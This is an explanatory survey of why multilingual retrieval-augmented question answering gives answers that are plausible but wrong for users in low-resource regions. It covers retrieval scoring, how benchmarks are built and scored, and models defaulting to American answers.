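# Cultural and linguistic misalignment in retrieval-augmented question answering: why plausible answers can be wrong for low-resource regions

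## How retrieval-augmented question answering works and how an answer can be wrong for a region

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a search component. The search component first picks out a few passages that seem relevant to the question from a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or the open web. The language model then writes an answer from the question and those passages. Developers use RAG because language models on their own produce false statements and lack information about specialised subjects, which a good passage can supply. Multilingual RAG applies the same method to questions, documents or both in several languages. An answer from such a system can be fluent and based on a real source but still be wrong for the country where the person asking lives.

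Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, in English, to choose the most popular sports team in Ethiopia from four options: coffee, LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Without search, the model picked Real Madrid. The right option was "coffee", which meant the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club, a football club in Addis Ababa with one of the largest followings in the country. The researchers suspect the model picked Real Madrid because the team appears very often in training text about popular teams. When the model could search the web, it chose correctly.

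The question comes from *BLEnD*, for which Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions the same questions about everyday life. The wrong options are answers from other countries. LG Twins is a South Korean baseball team, Persepolis is an Iranian football club, and Real Madrid would have been a good answer in Spain.

### From question to answer

Before a RAG system can answer questions, the developer cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. In a multilingual model, this should also hold across languages, so that an Amharic sentence and its English translation have similar embeddings. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it in the same way, and the retriever looks for the passages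 whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For a question q and a passage d it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. Dividing by their lengths as vectors makes the score depend only on their directions. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

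Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two to show the arithmetic. The question about Ethiopia's most popular team has the embedding (3, 4). A general passage on sport in Ethiopia, which names no club, has (5, 12), and a passage about the Ethiopian Coffee club has (4, 3). The general passage's cosine similarity to the question is (3×5 + 4×12)/(5×13) = 63/65, or about 0.97. The club passage's is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. The general passage therefore ranks first, although only the club passage contains the answer.

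Something similar happened in the real case, when Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried not only web search but also a collection of cultural texts they had compiled. In one setting, the only passage that met the system's relevance check was about Ethiopian sport in general and didn't mention the club. The model still answered correctly. The researchers guess that the passage steered it away from answers from other countries, an effect that is useful but not dependable. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the search found the fact.

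Embedding search is quick but rough, so many systems fetch more passages than they need and pass them to a reranker. This is a slower model that processes the question together with each passage and keeps the best few. Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, fetched 50 Wikipedia passages for each question and kept five, using a lighter second pass that compared embeddings again with only the numerator of the formula. The prompt, which is the text the answering model receives, contained the five passages, the question, the language in which to reply, and an instruction to answer from the "reference evidence". It did not include the questioner's country. The answering models tested were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Command R 35B.

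### Four ways to search across languages

A developer who expects questions in Amharic has to decide which documents to search. Ranaldi and colleagues compare four approaches, and most later work on multilingual RAG uses some version of them.

The system can limit its search to documents in the language of the question, which the papers call monoRAG. For an Amharic question, it searches Amharic text, which may well include local sources but may also be a very small collection.

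English pivoting (called tRAG in the papers) means translating the question into English and searching English documents. The collection is far larger, but it contains only what people have written in English, and a bad translation can ruin the search. One Spanish test question asked who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", a Spanish name for the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". Google Translate turned the name into "Tinkerbell of the Place", so the retriever returned passages about the fairy from *Peter Pan*, the films about her, her creator J. M. Barrie, and "Jingle Bells". These passages resembled the translated question in meaning or wording, but none mentioned Mozart, the correct answer.

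A pooled index (MultiRAG) holds documents in all languages, and the retriever ranks them together. An Amharic question can now retrieve passages in Amharic, English or Arabic, and the answering model receives the highest-scoring ones, whatever their languages. Mixing languages can cause problems, such as an answer in the wrong language.

The last arrangement (CrossRAG) also searches a pooled index, but the system translates the retrieved passages into English before the model reads them, which makes them easier for the model to work with. Because translation happens after ranking, it cannot recover a local passage that ranked sixth when the system kept five.

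All four arrangements sort documents by language. None of them sorts by country, which for many questions is the thing that decides the answer.

### What kind of fact the question asks for

Some questions have the same answer in every country. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a collection of exam questions in 91 languages, divides factual questions into four types by how their answers depend on place.

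A region-agnostic question, such as one about arithmetic or the laws of physics, has the same answer everywhere. The answer to a region-conditional question depends on the country, as with the voting age, the speed limit or the emergency phone number. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on training models to take account of location, includes some region-conditional questions that are easy to overlook, such as which agency publishes the census and which school grades count as primary.

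Region-anchored and region-embedded questions both concern one particular place and have a fixed answer. The answer to a region-anchored question, such as a country's capital or the date of a major war, is widely documented, usually in English as well. The answer to a region-embedded question is found mainly in local-language or specialist sources. Romanou and colleagues give traditional musical instruments, local cooking and historical figures little known elsewhere as examples.

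The labelling procedure checks the question types in a set order. It first checks whether the answer would change with the jurisdiction, so a question about the voting age in Kenya is region-conditional even though it names Kenya. The boundary between region-anchored and region-embedded questions is less clear, because it depends on judging whether major English-language reference works reliably record the fact. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made these judgements for the whole collection. Two people who independently labelled a sample of 100 questions agreed on 76 of them, which is respectable but leaves many questions that could be labelled either way.

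The Ethiopian Coffee question is arguably one of those. English Wikipedia's article on the club mentions its large following, which suggests the question is region-anchored. But people tend to know which team their country likes best from living there, and an encyclopedia may never state it outright. Without the words "in Ethiopia", the question would be region-conditional.

These types of question fail at different points in the pipeline. A search on a region-conditional question usually returns many answers, but most are for other countries. For a region-embedded question, the collection may contain no answer, in which case better ranking will not help.

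### Three ways of being wrong

Some answers are false. Myung and colleagues had people review GPT-4 answers that had failed automatic scoring. GPT-4 had answered "Ruslan Cfrov" when asked for the most famous basketball player in Azerbaijan. No famous basketball player has that name.

Other answers are true, but of another country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, without retrieval, questions that name no country. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the United States Constitution, 17 September 1787. Asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, a model answered "911", which is right for Mexico and the United States but wrong for Spain, where the number is 112. The Real Madrid answer is the same kind of error. These errors are harder to spot than an invented basketball player because anyone who looks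 up the claim will find good sources for it.

The third failure is an answer that is factually correct but unsuitable for its readers. In the same review of GPT-4, 18.33% of the answers about North Korea used words that only South Koreans use. Those answers had already failed the automatic scoring, so they are not clear examples of this failure, but a correct answer in the same vocabulary would still sound foreign to a North Korean. For West Java, in Indonesia, GPT-4 often answered food questions with seblak, a well-known dish from the region. Seblak does come from West Java, but giving it as the answer to question after question about what people there eat is stereotyping. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues make a related distinction between knowing facts about a culture and writing like someone who has lived in it, and they argue that tests of factual knowledge do not measure the ability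 to write that way.

Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning, as the embedding model has learned to represent it, and does not test for any of these failures. A passage that gives 911 as the emergency number and one that gives 112 are about the same subject in nearly the same words, so both will lie close to the question. If the question names no country, the score does little to favour the right one. For the same reason, a false statement lies about as close to the question as the true statement it resembles. An embedding may carry some trace of dialect or tone, but the score does not measure whether a North Korean reader would find the wording odd.

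Naming a country in the question, such as Ethiopia, helps retrieve passages about that country. But a single score covers the whole question, so a passage can score well by matching only half of it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found this with questions about whether a behaviour is acceptable in a given country. Several times, the retrieved texts concerned the right country but a different situation, or the right situation in a different country. A reranker compares the question and passage more closely, but it usually ranks by relevance too, and a passage about another country's emergency number is highly relevant to a question about emergency numbers. Lee, Song and Kang (2026), in *CORAL*, call such evidence "semantically relevant yet culturally misaligned", and their system scores each passage's fit with the cultural context separately from its relevance.

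### What "low-resource" means, and why a language is not a place

A search can only rank what people have written, and some languages have far more digital text than others. The most common scale for comparing languages' digital resources comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which places nearly 2,500 languages in six classes. It classifies them by the number of labelled datasets (texts that people have annotated for training or testing) in two research catalogues, and by the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled text.

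| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Amharic, Swahili, Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Bengali | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Korean, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, French | 7 | 2.5 billion |

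A low-resource language is one in the lower classes, but researchers draw the line in different places. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) places most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3, while Lee and colleagues put class 3 in a middle group. Ranaldi and colleagues use a language's share of a large web crawl and of Wikipedia instead of the scale. Classes 0 to 2, which include Amharic, are low-resource on either reading of the scale. An average over "low-resource languages" may therefore cover quite different languages in different papers.

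A language's class also depends on which datasets one counts. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) added datasets from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and 87 languages changed class.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data is available in it. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which has 29 million speakers, with Somali, which has 18 million. The two catalogues held 69 datasets for Dutch and 2 for Somali, and Wikipedia had about two million articles in Dutch and about 5,500 in Somali.

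The scale classifies languages, but a question's language may not show which country it comes from. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language in 29 countries, from Switzerland to Haiti, and a question in French about the tax year could come from any of them. One country can also have many languages. Romanou and colleagues collected exam questions from India in 14 languages, from Nigeria in 13 and from Ethiopia in 4. Customs can also vary within a country, so Myung and colleagues treat West Java separately from the rest of Indonesia. A question typed in Addis Ababa might well be in English, as the Ethiopian Coffee question was.

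A region can be poorly documented even when plenty of text exists in its language. Korean is in class 4, with a large body of text online, most of it presumably from South Korea. When Myung and colleagues asked GPT-4 in Korean about everyday life, it scored 31.63 percentage points lower on questions about North Korea than on those about South Korea.

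## How tests of regional knowledge are built and scored

GPT-4's 31-point gap between North and South Korea depends on which questions the researchers asked and which answers they accepted. Other teams have made different choices, so their scores measure different things. Some teams translate English questions into other languages, as in *MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2020). Myung and colleagues asked people in many countries the same everyday questions. Others collect questions that originated locally. *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024) takes them from web forums and native speakers, *NativQA Framework* (Alam, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) gets them from search engines, and Romanou and colleagues used exams.

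| Test | Origin of the questions | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKQA* | English web searches, translated | 10,000 questions, each in every language | 26 |
| *BLEnD* | 500 everyday questions, answered in 16 countries and regions | 15,000 short-answer and 37,557 multiple-choice items | 13 (multiple-choice in English only) |
| *CaLMQA* | Web forums and hired native speakers | 1,471 questions in 2024, 51,700 in 2025 | 23 |
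| *NativQA* | Questions that search engines suggest for a location | Over 300,000 question–answer pairs | 7 |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | School, professional and licence exams | Over 220,000 items | 91 |

### Translated English questions

Longpre and colleagues started with 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google in English. Five annotators searched the web for each answer. If at least two agreed, the test used their answer, and otherwise one of the researchers decided. Where possible, the team linked the answer to Wikidata, a public database that lists the names of people, places and things in many languages. Professional translators living in the target regions then translated the questions. Every language has the same 10,000 questions, so a lower score in Thai than in German can't be because Thai speakers asked harder questions.

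This design works only if the right answer stays the same when the language changes. Longpre and colleagues checked that on a sample of just over 1% of the data. Graders rejected between 8% and 11% of the answers in German, Spanish, Thai and Chinese. Differences between countries accounted for 44% of the problems. The television show *Man v. Food*, for example, has eight seasons in English but five in its German version. The team concluded that fewer than 4% of answers become wrong because of geography or culture.

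In *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) took 3,000 English questions from *MKQA* and two similar datasets, had GPT-4.1 translate them into seven languages, and had it search the web for an answer suited to each language's locale. Three annotators checked each case where the answers conflicted. The researchers got a very different result, with 2,356 of the 3,000 questions (78.5%, though the paper prints 73.9%) having an answer that changes in at least one language. For example, if asked how long the Twin Towers took to build, an American would think of the World Trade Center, which took 11 years, but in Korean the same words can mean the LG Twin Towers in Seoul, which took four.

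Some of the disagreement comes from how *XLQA* counts questions, since its total includes any question whose answer changes in at least one of seven languages. But if 4% changed in each language, the total could be at most 7 × 4 = 28%. The rest probably comes from how hard each team looked for a local answer. Longpre's graders judged whether an existing answer was acceptable, while Roh and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to produce one that reflected the locale. A Korean speaker might well accept 11 years as an answer about the Twin Towers even if they wouldn't have suggested it.

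Models score much lower on the questions that Roh and colleagues labelled locale-sensitive. Averaged over eight languages, Gemma 3 12B's answers exactly matched the reference 42.7% of the time on the other questions and 20.1% on the locale-sensitive ones. But its score in English fell almost as far, from 59.1% to 37.7%. Missing local knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop in English, so the locale-sensitive questions may simply be harder.

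Few translated questions need a local source, even if many have a second, local answer. They reflect the interests of English speakers, who mostly ask about topics covered in English. For example, *MKQA* includes the question of which country produces the most pistachios. People can find the answer, Iran, without a Persian document.

Tests of RAG systems often strengthen this tilt towards English. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) used *MKQA* to test question answering in Korean, Finnish and Chinese. Measuring retrieval required gold documents, meaning documents marked as containing the correct answer, which *MKQA* lacks. The study therefore kept only the 2,827 questions that also appear in an English dataset with gold documents from Wikipedia. On such a test, a system succeeds at retrieval by finding the right English page.

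When Longpre and colleagues translated each question into English and searched English Wikipedia, the top passage contained the answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 42.6% when they searched the Wikipedia in the question's own language. The comparison isn't clean, because the English search used embeddings and the other matched keywords. It also doesn't establish that translating into English first works best for questions in general, since these questions were originally in English.

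*MKQA* also has little to say about low-resource languages. It includes Khmer, but not Hindi, Bengali, Amharic or Swahili.

### The same questions in every country

Myung and colleagues collected questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work from at least two people in each of 16 countries and regions, rather than starting from English speakers' interests. They then removed any question that made sense in only one country and turned the remaining 500 into templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each place answered every question.

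Comparing the results across countries shows large differences. Across the 16 models tested in 2024, the average short-answer score was 79% for questions about the United States in English and 12% for questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Some of that gap is due to language. For Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and West Java, the models did better on the same questions in English.

However, the filtering excludes questions about a festival, law or crop disease that exists in only one country, because every country has to answer the same questions. *BLEnD* therefore measures whether a model knows the local answer to a general question, but not whether it can handle questions that only local people would think to ask, which are probably the ones that English sources cover worst.

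Five people are also a small sample for determining what a country eats or plays. On average, the most popular answer received 3.16 of the five votes. In Northern Nigeria, the researchers collected nearly two "I don't know" responses per question, compared with 0.42 in South Korea. The short-answer scoring accepts any annotator's answer, so a model can get credit for a minority view. Elsewhere, the team required annotators to have lived in the region for over half their lives, but it couldn't find enough such people for North Korea. The low North Korean scores at the end of the previous section are therefore based on less reliable reference answers than the South Korean scores.

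### Questions that originate locally

Arora and colleagues wanted questions that translating English ones would not produce, and that need at least a paragraph to answer. For 11 languages with active question-and-answer forums, paid workers and the researchers collected real users' questions. For 12 low-resource languages, including Fijian, Kirundi and Wolof, they hired 29 native speakers to write questions. One Kirundi question asks why the first king of Burundi was called Ntare, which means "lion".

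Questions that people are paid to write may differ from questions that someone needed answered. The 2024 set was also small for some languages, with only ten questions each in Tongan and Papiamento. Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) later enlarged *CaLMQA* to 51,700 questions. The 2024 set had human-written reference answers for only one low-resource language, Kirundi, because collecting the others would have cost too much. Without reference answers, someone who knows the subject has to judge each response.

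The researchers ran a small study to test whether models find culturally specific questions harder than culturally neutral ones. The neutral questions, mostly about science and health, were translated from an English-language forum. In each of five languages (English, German, Hindi, Fijian and Kirundi), one native speaker rated the answers that Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B gave to ten questions of each kind. None of the models used retrieval.

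An answer to a neutral question had a 67% chance of being rated higher than an answer to a culturally specific one (50% would mean no difference). All 12 errors that the raters noted about dates, names or events were in answers to culturally specific questions. Claude 3 Opus received the top rating for 56% of its answers to neutral questions and 32% of those to specific ones. It did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo on the neutral questions but worse on the specific ones, so a test made only of neutral questions would not have shown the difference between the two models.

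The comparison has weaknesses. Each language had only one rater, so low scores could reflect a strict rater or a bad model, and the researchers rightly draw no conclusions about individual languages. The two sets of questions also differ in subject. Questions about history and religion offer more chances to get a date wrong than questions about health, whatever the region.

*NativQA* is a tool for making tests. A user gives it a starting query, such as "visit Baladna Farm in Qatar", and a location. The tool sends the query to a search engine as if from that location and collects the questions under headings such as "People also ask", along with the engine's answers and links to their sources. It then searches again with related queries from the results. Annotators can remove bad questions, correct the answers using the linked pages, and check that each question is relevant to the location.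 An earlier project produced about 64,000 annotated question-answer pairs from nine locations this way. Alam and colleagues then ran the tool for 30 more locations, which brought the total to over 300,000 pairs.

These questions are close to what people really type, and they are easy to collect. But each answer comes from a web page that the search engine has already found, so the tool can't collect questions that the web doesn't answer. A region with few web pages will have many such questions. None of the 39 locations is in Africa south of Khartoum.

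### INCLUDE-2.0

Romanou and colleagues built *INCLUDE-2.0* from exams ranging from school history papers to driving tests. Native speakers and regional associations helped find the exams in 86 countries. The collection covers 91 languages, 32 of them African, and 127 combinations of language and country. About 78% of the questions come from new, unpublished data, so they are less likely to be in models' training data. Native speakers checked the extracted text against the originals and removed questions that depended on pictures or tables.

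The team tested 24 model configurations without retrieval, including four commercial frontier models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table averages the four frontier models' scores, weighting every language equally.

| Type of question | Original language (%) | English translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 77.2 | 75.2 |
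| Region-conditional | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| Region-anchored | 83.8 | 81.7 |
| Region-embedded | 69.3 | 60.8 |

In the original language, the models scored 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions, whose answers are mainly in local sources, than on region-anchored ones, which English sources also cover. The gap was 14.4 points for the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Correct answers about a country's capital and major wars are therefore a poor sign that a model will answer region-embedded questions correctly.

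Some of this gap comes from how the labels are defined. Region-embedded facts are those that English reference works don't reliably record, so models trained mostly on English text should do worse on them. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels and was also one of the models tested, and it might have labelled facts as region-embedded because it didn't recognise them. If so, its own gap should be unusually large, but at 13.6 points it is slightly below average. That makes this bias less likely, although the other models may fail to recognise the same facts, which would widen their gaps too.

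Two AI experts, working from English translations, relabelled 100 of the questions, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs 79.5% of the time on average. Speakers of the languages concerned might have labelled the questions differently.

#### Separating language from knowledge

A model can fail a question in Twi because it processes Twi poorly or because it lacks the relevant fact. To separate these causes, Romanou and colleagues asked every question twice, once in the original language and once in English. The model can be right in both languages, only in the original, only in English, or in neither. The table shows the share of each outcome for questions that concern a region (all types except region-agnostic). The first and last columns are calculated by subtraction from the paper's other figures.

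| Model | Right in both (%) | Only in the original (%) | Only in English (%) | Wrong in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

When a model answers a question correctly only in English, its error in the other language suggests trouble with that language rather than a missing fact. This pattern is common for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and uncommon for the frontier models. It can also arise by chance. A model that picked both answers at random, with a 25% chance of being right each time, would be right only in English 19% of the time (0.25 × 0.75).

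The researchers compared regional and region-agnostic questions to test whether regional facts are especially hard for models to access in the original language. Of the regional questions that Qwen 3 32B answered correctly in English, it got 32.7% wrong in the original language, compared with 26.9% for region-agnostic questions. This 5.8-point difference was the largest for any model, so most of the loss comes from difficulty with the language in general.

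Being right only in the original language is harder to interpret. The frontier models did this much more often than they were right only in English. Of 355 pairings of a frontier model with a language, 208 showed a statistically significant advantage for the original and two showed one for English. Perhaps the models learned these facts from local text and recall them better in the same language. But GPT-5.5 also made the translations, and people did not check them all. Bad translations would produce the same pattern by lowering the English scores. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the collection, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Yoruba spelling or grammar may make little sense in English.

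The questions that models get wrong in both languages matter most for RAG, since a document might supply the knowledge the models lack. Romanou and colleagues found that 23 models together did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of region-anchored and region-embedded questions. The share was higher for Ghana (34%), Nigeria (30%) and Ethiopia (25%). For Ghana and Nigeria, the models did significantly worse than chance on about half of these questions, which means they tended to choose the same wrong option. The models may share a false belief, or the exam's answer key may be wrong, and only someone who knows the subject could tell which.

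The overall ranking is also a weak guide to how well models perform in low-resource languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score but came first in only 55 of the 91 languages. In Oromo, spoken mainly in Ethiopia, the small Gemma 3 4B scored highest, at 27%, while Gemini scored 23%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so neither model is much use in Oromo without help.

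The researchers warn against comparing scores between countries, because the exams differ in subject and difficulty from country to country. Exams also tend to cover what schools and licensing bodies teach, so they are unlikely to include questions about when to plant teff or which clinic is open on a Sunday.

### What the answer options give away

The wrong options in a multiple-choice test can reveal the right one. In *BLEnD*'s question about Ethiopia's most popular sports team, a model could rule out Persepolis and LG Twins by their countries alone. It could choose "coffee" because Ethiopia is famous for coffee, without any information about the club of that name. Gemini 1.5 Flash still chose Real Madrid without search, so models don't always use such clues. But a correct choice may only show that the model can match things to countries.

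In tests by Myung and colleagues, models scored higher on multiple-choice questions than on short-answer ones. The researchers attribute this to keeping only questions with a clear typical answer, which may be part of the reason, along with the clues. The same countries tend to be hardest in both formats, with a correlation of 0.98 when both are in English. Multiple-choice tests can therefore be a fair way to rank countries while overstating how much a model knows about each one.

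*INCLUDE-2.0* uses options written for human candidates, who usually come from the same country, so eliminating foreign answers should help less. But the instructions name the question's country. This makes region-conditional questions fair, since a question about the speed limit otherwise has many right answers, but the test therefore can't show whether a model would work out the country by itself. Real users often leave the country out, and they don't supply four options.

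### What word overlap misses

When a model writes its own answer, the simplest scoring method is exact match, which gives one point if the answer is the same as a reference answer and none otherwise. Longpre and colleagues also use the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. Suppose the reference is "Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club". The answer "Coffee" refers to the right club and has P = 1 and R = 1/4, so its F1 is 0.4. The answer "Saint George Sport Club" names a rival team from the same city, but it shares two of its four words with the reference, so P and R are both 1/2 and its F1 is higher, at 0.5.

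Longer answers make the problem worse. "The emergency number in Spain is 911" differs from the correct sentence only in the number itself, which is the information the user needed. After removing "the", as the *MKQA* scoring does, five of the six words match and F1 is 0.83.

Longpre and colleagues reduce these errors by accepting alternative names from Wikidata, which helps most where Wikidata lists many. In their pistachio example, they accept six names for Iran in English and one in Khmer. Myung and colleagues reduce words to their basic forms before comparing them, which matters in languages where words have many endings. They report that some correct answers are still marked wrong. Such errors may be more common in languages with fewer tools for analysing words. If so, part of a low score is due to the scoring method.

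For *CaLMQA*'s paragraph-length answers, Arora and colleagues gave up on checking correctness automatically and checked only whether an answer was in the right language and free of endless repetition. Llama 3 70B answered in the wrong language 79% of the time. The language check failed for Balochi, Hiligaynon, Kirundi and Papiamento because the available software couldn't reliably recognise them.

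### What model judges are asked to judge

Human raters are expensive (Arora and colleagues paid about $720 to have 100 questions assessed), so many researchers now use a language model as the judge. Two benchmarks do this for multilingual RAG. Both take their questions from MIRACL, a dataset of questions that native speakers wrote in 18 languages, with Wikipedia passages in the same languages. Both give the model the passages, so they test how it answers, not whether a search would have found a good source.

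Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025), in *MEMERAG*, built a way to test model judges by comparing their labels with those of native speakers. They collected answers from five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, to 250 questions in each of English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. Native speakers then labelled all 2,322 sentences in the answers for faithfulness and relevance. A sentence is faithful if the passages support it, regardless of what the annotator knows about the world, and relevant if it bears on the question, regardless of the passages.

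Neither scale measures whether an answer fits the user's region. If someone in Spain asks for the emergency number and the passages describe the United States, "911" is faithful to the passages and relevant to the question. In a similar example from the benchmark, the model answers a French question about the fastest French trains with the S-103 and the CRH 3, which run in Spain and China. The annotator marked the sentence as directly answering the question but unsupported by the passages. If a passage had described those trains as the fastest, the answer could have passed on both scales.

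The researchers removed questions whose answers change with time, such as "Who is the president of Spain?", because passages written in different years could conflict. They did not check for questions whose answers change with place.

The native speakers agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.70 and 0.88 on faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures come from ten answers per language, since only one person labelled each of the others. Cruz Blandón and colleagues report that stronger models and more detailed prompts brought the judges closer to the human labels. All five languages they tested have plenty of text, including Hindi, which the team calls low-resource but which is in class 4 on the scale described earlier, alongside Korean. Judges may do much worse in languages with less text, such as Amharic or Kirundi.

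Thakur, Kazi and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, cover all 18 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Telugu, and rank 19 models. They measure seven features of each answer:

- whether it is in the right language
- whether it cites the relevant passages
- whether the cited passages support it
- how closely the cited passages match the question
- how many words it shares with a reference answer
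- how close a small language model judges it to be to that reference
- how fluent the same small model judges it to be

None of these features concerns the user's region either. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, because MIRACL has none written by people. If GPT-4 gave an answer that was right for another country, a system that gave the same answer would score higher on overlap than one that answered correctly for the user's region.

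To turn the features into a ranking, Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers on a sample of questions, then trained a cheaper statistical model to predict GPT-4o's ranking from the seven features. The two rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.909. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 19 models form 171 pairs, so 0.909 means that the rankings agree on about 163 of them. This high figure shows that the statistical model closely reproduces GPT-4o's ranking, but not that a Yoruba speaker would agree with either.

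## Questions that do not name a country

In real use, someone who needs an ambulance may ask only "What is the emergency phone number?" The answer depends on the country, so the system has to guess which one the user means. The language of the question narrows the guess more in some cases than in others. A question in Japanese probably concerns Japan, but one in Spanish could concern any of about 20 countries, and one in English could concern almost any country.

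### Which country models assume

Mor-Lan and colleagues created the LocQA test to measure these guesses. It has 44 questions, such as when the fiscal year starts, which electric plug households use and whether drivers can turn right on a red light. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and found the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. This produced 49 locales, counting a country once for each of its languages, and 2,156 answers (44 × 49). The translations had to avoid hinting at a country. In Hebrew, for example, the annotators used a general word for "parliament" because "Knesset" would point to Israel.

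The researchers put each question, without search or instructions, to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified which locales' answers appeared in each response. People who checked 80 of its judgements agreed with 92% of them.

Simply counting American answers would be misleading, because countries often share an answer. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States. The researchers therefore subtract the share of American answers that such overlaps would produce. For a language L, the US-bias score is

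$$B_{US}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\mathbb{1}\left[A_{US}(q)\in M(q,L)\right]}_{\text{observed}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{|Q|\,|C_L|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c\in C_L}\mathbb{1}\left[A_{US}(q)=A(q,c)\right]}_{\text{expected}}$$

Q is the set of questions, and C_L is the set of countries for language L. A(q,c) is the correct answer in country c, A_US(q) is the American answer, and M(q,L) is the set of answers in the model's response. 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The observed term is the share of responses that include the American answer. The expected term is the average share of countries where that answer is correct. If a language has four countries and the American answer is correct in two of them, that question's share is 2/4.

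The correction makes a large difference to the questions about law, such as whether carrying pepper spray is illegal. American answers appeared in 58.9% of responses to these questions, but 53.8% would be expected because many countries have the same rules, so the bias was only 5.1 percentage points. Questions about the state and country, such as what the emergency number is, produced fewer American answers (40.6%), but only 10.3% would be expected from overlap, so the bias was about 30 points.

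Mor-Lan and colleagues found that American answers appeared in 50% of outputs for questions in the 11 languages other than English, against an expected 26%. The average bias was therefore 24 percentage points, and individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4.

| Type | What the response does | Share of responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives the correct local answer and adds the American one | 17.5 |
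| Selection | Prefers the option that matches the US when the language's countries differ | 8.7 |
| Erasure | Gives the American answer in place of the local one | 6.5 |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the US | 1.4 |

Most of the remainder is coincidental overlap, as with the Indonesian drinking age.

The largest category, intrusion, includes some reasonable answers. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model replied that it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Korean speakers in Seoul and Los Angeles would both find the right code in that list. Selection and erasure together make up 15.2% of responses. That figure is probably a better estimate than the 50% figure of how often a reader would get the American answer instead of a local one.

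A low US bias score isn't always a good sign, because models that gave fewer concrete answers tended to have less US bias. In 18.2% of responses, the judge found neither a local answer nor the American one. The ranking of models stayed similar without those responses.

### Large countries and small ones

LocQA also measures which countries models favour within a language. Its regional score divides a country's share of the matching answers by the share it would have if the model favoured no country, so a score of 1 is neutral. In French, France scored above 1, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo scored below 1. In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

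Countries with more speakers scored higher, but with diminishing returns. A country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher. This relationship explains 41% of the variation in scores between locales, so other factors matter too. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers but scored low, perhaps because much less online French text comes from there than from France.

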